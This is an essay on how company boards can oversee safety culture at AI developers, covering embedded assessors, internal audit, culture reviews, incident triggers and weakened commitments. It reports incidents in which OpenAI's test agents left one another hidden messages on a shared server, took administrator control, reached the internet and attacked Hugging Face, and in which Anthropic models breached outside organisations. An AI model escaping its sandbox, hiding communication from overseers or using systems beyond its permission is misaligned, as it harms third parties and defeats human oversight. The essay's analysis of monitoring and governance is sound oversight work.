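A chief executive might hire a consultant to review how teams treat safety tests, give her the written policies, and suggest eight managers for her to interview. If she sends her draft to the company's lawyers and wants more work from him next year, her report will probably find that awareness of safety is high. A board committee could instead hire her, let her read the launch records and choose whom to interview, and receive her draft on the same day as management. She might still reach the wrong conclusion, but she would have seen evidence that could contradict the managers.

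The company being assessed is usually the only available source of funding for this work. METR accepts no money from AI companies and relies on donations and public funds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. That removes one reason to please a developer, but few organisations can afford to work for free. Some critics compare private AI assessors to accounting firms with conflicts of interest, and think only governments should do the job. Until governments do, a board can at least fix the fee in advance and bar the assessor from selling anything else to management.

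The prospect of a job can bias an assessor as much as fees can. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods before assessors join a developer's competitors, mainly to protect trade secrets. A board should apply one to jobs at the developer itself, since an assessor who hopes to work there has a reason to judge it leniently.

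Charnock and colleagues also recommend that assessors get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that the company give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. A senior executive would answer for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's SSC or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reasons for refusals would be especially useful to directors. If management turned down nine requests in a quarter and seven concerned the same team, the committee would know to look into that team.

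### Anthropic's terms

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded assessors, who could verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent assessors employee-like access. But in negotiations, Reuters reported in October, both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, although Anthropic had recently become more open, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

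On 15 October, Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic otherwise encourages its staff to treat them as colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

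METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. This is a good compromise because it keeps the redacted information secret while letting METR tell readers when it thinks Anthropic removed something it should have left in.

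METR is the only assessor with terms this generous. Anthropic is developing three tiers of assessor, with METR in the highest. Assessors in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier would get more information and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could challenge. A director who hears that "independent experts" have reviewed a model should ask which tier they were in.

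Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects its assessors to be independent, for example by owning no shares in the company and taking no funding from it. That condition may be hard to apply to Faculty, another planned assessor. Faculty belongs to the consultancy Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Because of this tie, a board should give the opinion of Faculty's staff less weight than METR's, even if they are honest.

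### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own agreement, so the public knows more about some than others.

| Assessor | Scope | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems | Six people for four months | The public, in two reports, after redactions |
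| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Help with monitoring and correcting models in training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second, broader assessment awaits agreement on scope | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | Six weeks from early December, on OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | The public, for released models only; the SSC gets everything |

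**Talking to employees.** Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, says Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She believes only two of them are allowed to talk to employees.

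**Attestation.** Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to Apollo's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, because an engineer's remark over lunch may be mistaken. The rule also does little harm when the remark is about a technical system. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two days, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs. But if she says she kept quiet about it because her vice-president punishes people who report bad news, the logs can't confirm this, and OpenAI would have to confirm an accusation against its own executive before Apollo could publish it. The rule therefore keeps much of what an outside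 assessor might learn about culture from being published.

**Redaction.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report but has accepted a broader limit. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included internal models, so the public may learn less about the kind of model that has caused the most trouble. Both assessors can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

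Transluce takes disagreements over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. If that fails, it can also raise the matter with the SSC directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. For a board, these are the best terms in the pilot because they give directors evidence that management has not edited. The SSC would benefit more if Transluce could bring complaints about executives to it first.

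### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It may request more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. According to Boise State Public Radio, Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

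Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that an investigator is not independent if the company has the final say over much of the investigation. It adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Each of these grounds is reasonable, but together they could cover almost any document at an AI developer.

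Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Mowshowitz still thinks all four are good choices and the work is valuable, provided that OpenAI treats the pilot as a first step.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list, and ask OpenAI to confirm things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

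The critics are right that OpenAI's pilot falls short of the employee-like access it promised, because assessors can speak only to approved staff and can't read Slack. The pilot may still teach OpenAI and its assessors something important about its models. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a developer can offer much more access without publishing its trade secrets. The SSC could compare the two sets of terms line by line and ask management to justify each difference.

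### Does anyone assess culture?

No current scheme assesses culture as its main subject. Technical assessors examine what a model does and whether the company's safeguards would catch it, while culture reviewers examine how people respond to those findings. If a monitor flags 200 suspicious actions by AI agents in a month and staff close 150 of the flags unread, a technical assessor can check whether the monitor should have flagged 300. A culture reviewer would try to find out why staff didn't read the 150 and whether anyone considered objecting.

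Anthropic's arrangement comes closest. METR may report on safety practices and incidents, and its staff can talk fairly freely to the people involved. If five engineers made the same complaint about a manager, the published terms would not obviously prevent METR from reporting it. But METR specialises in evaluating AI systems and did not choose its staff for their skill at interviewing frightened people.

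OpenAI's pilot is further from examining conduct. Mowshowitz points out that none of its four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, might go slightly further, because OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its decisions to release models. A reviewer who saw those decisions could check whether bad results had ever delayed a launch.

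This gap has mattered more since November, when California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Four studies of models and monitoring won't give the directors much evidence about whether he is right.

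### An internal audit function

A board can also use assessors from inside the company. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed that AI developers set up a permanent team to check how well the company manages risk. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through the audit committee.

Schuett bases this on the Three Lines Model, a way of dividing responsibility for risk. The teams that build and sell a product are responsible for managing its risks. Specialists, such as safety or compliance staff, support and challenge those teams. Internal auditors stay out of daily operations and tell the board whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. Most listed companies use the model, and it is especially popular in finance.

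At an AI developer, the safety researchers who test a model would challenge the team that built it, and an internal auditor would check whether the challenge had any effect. Schuett thinks internal audit could find practices that don't work and give directors a more accurate view of the risks. Employees could also take concerns to the auditors. Unlike Apollo's assessors, auditors could read Slack, talk to anyone, and stay longer than four months.

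Schuett admits that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. Commonwealth Bank found that having internal auditors is not enough. The board committee should therefore have the power to hire and dismiss the chief auditor and set her pay. It could also ask an outsider to check her team's work every few years.

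Adoption seems to have been slow. A follow-up paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), still treated the idea as something for developers to set up, with lessons to come once they had experience of it. It discussed how far auditors should look beyond individual models, what technical information they need, whether to hire them or bring them in from outside, and how often they should report. A company may already have internal auditors who check its accounts but have never reported on safety, which isn't what Schuett proposed, so a director should ask for their last three safety reports.

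### The White House accord and Illinois law

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a board that found its company ignoring it could object but could not cite a legal breach.

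OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees for safety, and both could probably satisfy much of the accord without asking their staff how managers treat bad news.

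Illinois has gone further with its law SB 315. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with one section of the law. That section, which Charnock and colleagues quote, also requires developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

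A yearly audit required by law will be harder to drop than a voluntary pilot. But it measures compliance, and a company can comply with a rule its staff consider pointless. Directors could learn more from the audit if their own committee chose the auditor and asked for a separate letter on anything that looked wrong but broke no rule. Financial auditors often write such letters to a company's board after checking its accounts.

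### Terms of reference for a culture review

Because none of these schemes covers culture, a board that wants a culture review will have to commission one. The reviewers should include people who know how to interview staff and observe meetings, as the Dutch central bank's examiners do, and at least one engineer who can read test records. The committee could give them terms like these:

1. **Question.** When people here doubt that a launch is safe, do they say so, and what happens to the doubt and to them? The reviewers should not have to decide whether the culture is "healthy".
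2. **Client.** The board's safety committee chooses the reviewers, signs the contract and fixes the fee in advance. They have done no work for management in the past three years and will do none for the next two.
3. **Records.** The reviewers may read launch decisions, test logs, staff messages about them, complaints, and decisions on pay and promotion. If management refuses a request, it gives the committee its reasons in writing within five working days.
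4. **People.** The reviewers draw at least 60 names at random from the staff list and may interview anyone else. Any employee or contractor may contact them. No manager attends, and the company does not learn who spoke to them.
5. **Evidence.** The reviewers may report what several people told them without the company's confirmation, but they say how many people said it and whether any records support it.
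6. **Urgent findings.** If the reviewers find an immediate danger, they tell the committee's chair the same day.
7. **Draft.** The committee and management receive the same draft at the same time. Management has ten working days to correct facts, and the committee sees every change it requests.
8. **Publication.** The company publishes the reviewers' own summary within 60 days. It may remove trade secrets, security details, privileged material and personal information, and the reviewers may state publicly that a removal was unjustified.
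9. **Return visit.** The same reviewers come back after a year to check what has changed.

Reviewers who interview 60 randomly chosen employees have about a 95% chance of meeting someone who knows about a problem, even if only one employee in 20 does.

Outside reviewers can't promise to keep everything from a court. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal judge ordered the company to hand over its security consultant's report. Reviewers at OpenAI should expect California's lawyers to ask for their report, so they should leave names out of their notes from the start and tell interviewees about the risk. The committee could have a law firm run the review to give the review's records more protection, but management might later use that protection as a reason to publish nothing. The committee should settle this with the lawyers before the first interview.

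## Act on warning signs and changes to safety commitments

A board has to decide in advance which warning signs staff must report to it, how quickly, and what happens next. Some signs need a response within hours, while a culture review takes months. Part-time directors can't work out a response to each one as it appears, and the engineers who see it first may not know whether it is serious enough to raise with a director. Delaware's duty of oversight gives boards a legal reason to plan ahead, since directors who learn of a warning sign must respond in good faith.

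### Set the triggers first

A board can respond to a warning sign by asking management a question, delaying a launch or test, halting work, or opening an inquiry. If it decides beforehand which events call for which response, nobody has to argue during a crisis about how serious an event is. The table shows invented levels for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Event | Who must hear, and how fast | What follows |
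|---|---|---|
| A team runs a test without a safeguard that company policy requires | The safety committee, in a monthly list | A question, which management answers in writing within ten working days |
| A safety problem returns after staff reported it fixed | The committee's chair, within three days | A delay, until someone outside the team confirms the cause |
| An AI system gets out of its test environment, or takes control of a computer it had no permission to use | The chair, within 24 hours | A halt, which staff order themselves; only the committee can approve a restart |
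| An AI system harms someone outside the company, or staff fail to report an escape | The whole committee, the same day | An inquiry by people who had no part in the events |

Staff should be able to halt a test without asking permission. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, so a committee that had to meet before halting the test could easily have acted too late. Restarting a test can wait for directors, because a delay of a few days rarely matters.

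Most alarms under such rules will be false. Suppose the third rule stops 20 tests a year for three days each, and 19 of the alarms are false. The company loses 57 days of work on individual tests, managers complain, and some teams start to describe escapes in milder terms. But OpenAI probably lost more work than that in its pauses after the Hugging Face attack. The committee can also loosen a rule after a year if it has learned nothing from the alarms.

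### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives a detailed chronology of the incident. The agents were supposed to work separately and mostly offline, but they shared a server from which they could install software. They began leaving one another messages on it and found a way through it to the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they decided |
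|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI has not described any decision |
| 27 June | Security responders traced an alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the server as a message board | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5–6 July | The server had failed late on 4 July, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt it |
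| 7 July | The leaders of the response had not learned of the message board | Staff resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed the attack on Hugging Face | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began to investigate and to stop the tests |
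| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had collected matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test |
| 21 July | The company understood that its models had carried out the attack | It went public, and said it was briefing the SSC on new controls |
| 23–29 July | Staff found a further version of the main model still running | They shut down all work with that family of models |

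The most serious failure in this chronology came between 27 June and 5 July. Responders had already worked out that the agents were using the server to communicate, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash eight days later did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the server, which erased the messages as a side effect. The agents found another way to communicate the day after the tests resumed.

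Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. A board needs to distinguish between missing a sign and failing to act on one. The company missed the attack, which better monitoring might have caught. On 27 June, however, staff saw the sign, understood much of it and let the test continue.

Directors should also keep the first account management gives them and compare it with later ones. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, though it acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its own systems. The later chronology shows that OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. On 26 August OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have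 triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day it wrote that they "could have". Only the first wording is an admission of a mistake, so a director might reasonably ask management which one it means.

### What is missing from the public account

No public document mentions the SSC in connection with these events before 21 July. On that day OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their impact. A week later it said that once its review was complete, it would take the results to the SSC and the internal Safety Advisory Group. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it informed the SSC of the earlier incidents and what the committee did in response.

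Kolter, the SSC's chair, seems to consider such incidents part of the committee's job. He told the Associated Press that it dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", in an interview carried by Fortune (2025). If nobody told the committee about the escapes in May and June, OpenAI needs a rule requiring staff to report them. But if the committee was told, the directors share responsibility for letting the tests resume, and a reporting rule would not fix that.

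The independent investigation can't settle the matter. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described in detail how about 700 agents came to join the attack, but it did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators said the agreed period began on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

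OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they point out in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. Although their report is valuable evidence about the agents, it is very weak evidence about the people.

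According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller inquiry should examine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower initial investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. A board should add the human decisions to that list. For this incident, the SSC would want to know who approved the restart on 7 July, what they had read, and whether anyone objected.

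### Tools, staffing or culture?

Part of the failure was technical. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in most of its internal coding work and many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack, which began on a Saturday. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI was judging its own monitors and had already studied the incident closely.

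In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that monitoring models took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. It said it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. That was a defensible way to use limited resources, but it turned out to be wrong. A safety committee could ask each quarter for a list of unmonitored work and the reason for each gap.

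The way staff were organised also contributed. OpenAI says this kind of misbehaviour does not fit neatly into either safety or security, and may need people from several specialist teams. A security responder looks for intruders, and one who traces an alarm to the company's own hacking test has an understandable reason to relax, because agents in that test are supposed to hack. An alignment researcher might have worried more about the same finding. The server failed on a public holiday, and OpenAI has not published how many people were on duty.

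Some evidence also points to a cultural problem. Staff noticed trouble on three occasions, and the testing continued or resumed after each. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If the letter from members of Congress is right, executives had also told two worried employees that tests had to move fast. This is consistent with a shared assumption that a test continues unless somebody can prove it is dangerous.

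It does not prove that such an assumption existed. OpenAI has published no interviews with the people involved, and outsiders don't know how many other tests staff halted that summer. The SSC could learn a lot in a week by asking the team that saw the message board in May whom it told, and the responders of 27 June whether they believed they were allowed to stop the test. It should also request a list of every test that staff had halted in the previous year. A new procedure may be enough if the May team told nobody because no procedure existed, but the problem will be harder to fix if the team told a manager who saw no reason to pass the news on.

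OpenAI's new rules do at least reverse the burden of proof. After the most severe alerts, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers, and it has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. But its published outline doesn't require staff to tell the SSC at any point, and the committee should insist on such a requirement.

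### The SSC's delays

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, its requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript.

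The informal delays may be more important than the two formal ones. A committee that asks for missing data and waits for it can slow a launch without a confrontation, and management learns to bring better evidence next time. But informal delays are harder to measure. If a model came out ten days late after the SSC asked for another test, but the engineers needed eight of those days anyway to fix a fault, the committee's request added two days.

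Kolter did not say when the delays happened, how long they lasted or which models they affected in the testimony that the coalition quotes. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked for delays only when they would cause little disruption. His evidence also concerns models that were nearly ready for release. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a committee that concentrated on launches might not have reviewed it. He testified on 12 May, two weeks before OpenAI's earliest disclosed sighting of the message board.

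The SSC could answer most of these questions by keeping a log of every delay, formal or informal, with the reason, the number of days and what was found in the extra time. It could then publish the totals once a year without naming unreleased models.

### The pauses of summer 2026

After the attack, OpenAI immediately paused research-cluster runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI said the cost and the delays to its research were great, and there is no reason to doubt it.

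Part of this response followed a threshold OpenAI had set in advance. Its Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model needs strong safeguards during development as well as at release. In early August, staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra had reached this level while still in development. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and added monitoring for all use of Astra with tools. Nobody had to debate whether the finding was important, because a written rule already covered it. But in late August, OpenAI was still developing its triggers for models that misbehave during tests.

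But the public can't tell whether the board was involved in the pauses. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. *Path to Astra* (2026), in which OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and explained why it thought the model was safe to release, does not mention the SSC.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in scope and sophistication. Anthropic's models did not have to break out of a sandbox, because staff had accidentally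 left them outside one. This makes the incidents less alarming as evidence about the models, but not about the company, because a wrong setting is an ordinary mistake that a second person could have caught.

Anthropic responded similarly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's best-known pause was shorter but applied to training on all its latest models intended for release. These differences don't show which company was more careful, because that depends on how much risky work each was doing. Anthropic's public disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's and at least three months after Anthropic's first breach. Anthropic's directors should ask for a dated table like OpenAI's, which would show how long staff knew before the company disclosed.

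### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

A developer can also weaken its safeguards by editing a published promise. The edit doesn't trigger an incident alert, management may present it as an update, and the directors who approve it may not see it as a warning sign.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic rebuilt the policy around safety roadmaps and public risk reports.

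The argument for the change is serious. If Anthropic stopped while a less careful rival was equally advanced, the rival would build the dangerous model anyway, and Anthropic would lose its influence over how the industry behaves. A promise that the company would break under pressure is also worse than none, because regulators and staff may rely on it.

Anthropic's old pledge to pause was useful because it applied even when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. The new pledge applies only if Anthropic has a significant lead, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it does. In a close race no company has such a lead, so the new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

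This headline seems to have gone too far, since Anthropic paused some of its work six months later, in August, even though no pledge required it to. But the pause followed an embarrassing disclosure, and Anthropic chose how much to pause and for how long. Its board could restore some of the discipline by deciding now what evidence would prove that a rival was level with Anthropic, and by asking someone outside management to judge that evidence.

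### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has kept its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, and published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework beside it. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the revision focused more sharply on specific risks and set stronger requirements for reducing them. It wrote the later framework to satisfy the European code of practice and SB 53.

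Besides the coverage of internal models and the duties of the Safety Advisory Group, Not For Private Gain lists several other commitments that appear in the Preparedness Framework but not in the newer document. One is to stop further development of a model that reaches the Critical level. Another is to work with third parties on evaluations, where the newer document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The coalition thinks these omissions cast serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the missing promises.

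A lawyer would probably give a more ordinary explanation, which is that breaking the newer framework can bring penalties, so a company has good reason to promise only what the law requires there and put its higher ambitions elsewhere. The Preparedness Framework also remained in force, and OpenAI acted on it over Astra. The risk for culture is that staff learn which document carries penalties, and that an engineer with time for only one set of checks will complete the set a regulator can enforce.

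The Preparedness Framework also shows that a commitment can weaken through neglect. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. By September 2026 it was 17 months old, and it did not mention the new company structure or the SSC's power to require safeguards. It also did not specify what safeguards a model at the Critical level would need. OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached that level, but gave Astra the Critical rating on 1 September before making the update. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It maintained that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. They may have been, but the people who wanted to release Astra were deciding what safeguards it needed without requirements set in advance. The SSC could have prevented this by keeping track of when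 the review was due.

### Closing a safety team

OpenAI has repeatedly closed teams whose work was close to its mission. In May 2024 it closed the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, according to the AI newsletter Obsolete. It also disbanded a team that worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence. In February 2026 it closed its mission alignment team, which had worked to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), the company made the team's leader its chief futurist and confirmed that the members had moved to other roles. The leader has since left OpenAI.

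In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had made that team responsible for the technical work of assessing catastrophic risks and for reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI denied the newspaper's report. It told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for at least the biological and cyber risks.

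OpenAI's general defence is that the work continues elsewhere. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that Kolter made a similar point in court about two of the earlier closures, saying other teams were doing some of the research. They also reported that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. TNW makes a good case for spreading such people across teams, since a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them. Experts who sit with the engineers may have more influence on what gets built.

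However, dividing responsibility among more teams could make it more likely that information fails to reach the leaders who need it. This happened at OpenAI this summer, when what one group saw in May had not reached the leaders who needed it in July. Jain's position may solve the problem if she sees everything and can stop a launch. The word "some" in Kolter's testimony implies that other research ended. A board can check this by taking the closed team's last list of projects and asking who now works on each.

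### Questions to ask before approving a change

Management should bring any proposal to weaken a published safety commitment, or to close a team that helps to keep one, to the safety committee before it takes effect. The directors should have the old and new wording side by side and enough time to ask:

1. What would the old commitment have required us to do in the past year, or at the next three launches, that the new one would not?
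2. Who first asked for the change, and which deadline, launch or cost was on their mind?
3. Which members of staff disagree, and can we speak to them without their managers?
4. If the reason is competition, what do we know about the rival, who checked it, and when will we check again?
5. Does the new version still cover models that we use only inside the company?
6. If a team is closing, who takes over each unfinished project, and who will tell us when a model crosses a threshold?
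7. Will our announcement state plainly what we removed, or will readers have to compare the two versions themselves?
8. What would persuade us to restore the old commitment, and on what date will we look at it again?

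## Judge, pay and replace the chief executive

The chief executive is normally the only employee whom the directors themselves appoint, pay and dismiss. Proposals to weaken a commitment or close a team usually reach the board through the chief executive, who also chose many of the people who wrote them. Schein thought that staff learn what a company really values by watching what its leaders focus on, how they react in a crisis, and whom they promote. Replacing the chief executive can therefore change what hundreds of managers believe will help their careers.

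This is also the hardest power to use. Most of what directors know about the chief executive comes from him, and staff and investors may be more loyal to him than to the board. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within a week he returned as chief executive and most of them left the board.

### Appraisal and promotion

A yearly written appraisal lets a board raise problems long before it considers dismissal. The independent directors should carry it out without the chief executive in the room. In January, they and the chief executive might agree on what the mission requires that year, such as resolving every objection from testers before a launch and telling the board within 24 hours if an AI system escapes. In December, the directors would compare what happened with what was agreed.

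The most useful evidence may be a list of the important things directors learned from a newspaper or an employee rather than from the chief executive. For each one, directors note when he knew and when they found out. Suppose 12 serious events occur in a year. He reports nine within three days, and directors hear of the other three from staff a month later. He may simply have forgotten, but if the nine were about sales and the three were about safety, directors should ask him why. Asking him also gives him a chance to explain while everyone still remembers the details.

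Directors should also hear separately from each executive who reports to the chief executive. Some of these executives may want his job, so the interviewer should ask them about events they witnessed, not their opinion of his character.

Promotions probably influence staff more than anything in the appraisal. If a vice-president who overruled a tester becomes head of research, other managers will notice. The board could ask to approve the dozen most senior appointments and to see what happened the last time somebody asked each candidate for a delay.

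### Does linking pay to conduct work?

The evidence on tying executives' pay to social and environmental criteria is mixed. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that large American companies that adopted such criteria later reduced emissions and developed more green technology. But their boards may already have intended to change.

Boards also tend to set easy environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets. In *ESG Overperformance?*, Badawi and Bartlett (2024) examined executive bonuses at S&P 500 companies. About 2% of the companies that reported results missed all their ESG targets, while roughly a fifth missed all their financial ones. This difference is more likely due to easy ESG targets than to unusually good performance.

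A board can also tie a bonus to the wrong measure of safety. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. The following year, the company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its injury statistics, and it paid executives part of their safety bonus. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. Transocean's statistics mainly reflected how often people got hurt, which is a poor guide to whether a well is about to explode. An AI developer could make the same mistake by paying executives to keep the number of minor policy breaches low while its agents were learning to escape from their sandbox.

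Rewarding a low number of incidents also gives managers a reason not to report them. A board could instead cut executives' pay if they conceal a serious incident, but not if they report it promptly. To discourage executives from avoiding knowledge of incidents, the rule should cover any serious incident that their direct reports knew about for more than three days.

Boards can also take back pay, but they are often slow to do so. Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, largely to meet sales targets. The bank's board cancelled or recovered about $69 million of pay from its chief executive, John Stumpf. It acted only after a public scandal in 2016, though the Los Angeles Times had described the pressure on staff nearly three years earlier. The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank similarly found that the bank's pay system had "little sting" for senior managers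 until the bank faced legal action.

More recently, Microsoft made cybersecurity a factor in executives' bonuses after serious security failures, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his own bonus. The board paid him a cash bonus of $5.2 million for the year to June 2024, about half of what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, most of it in shares.

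### Pay at AI developers

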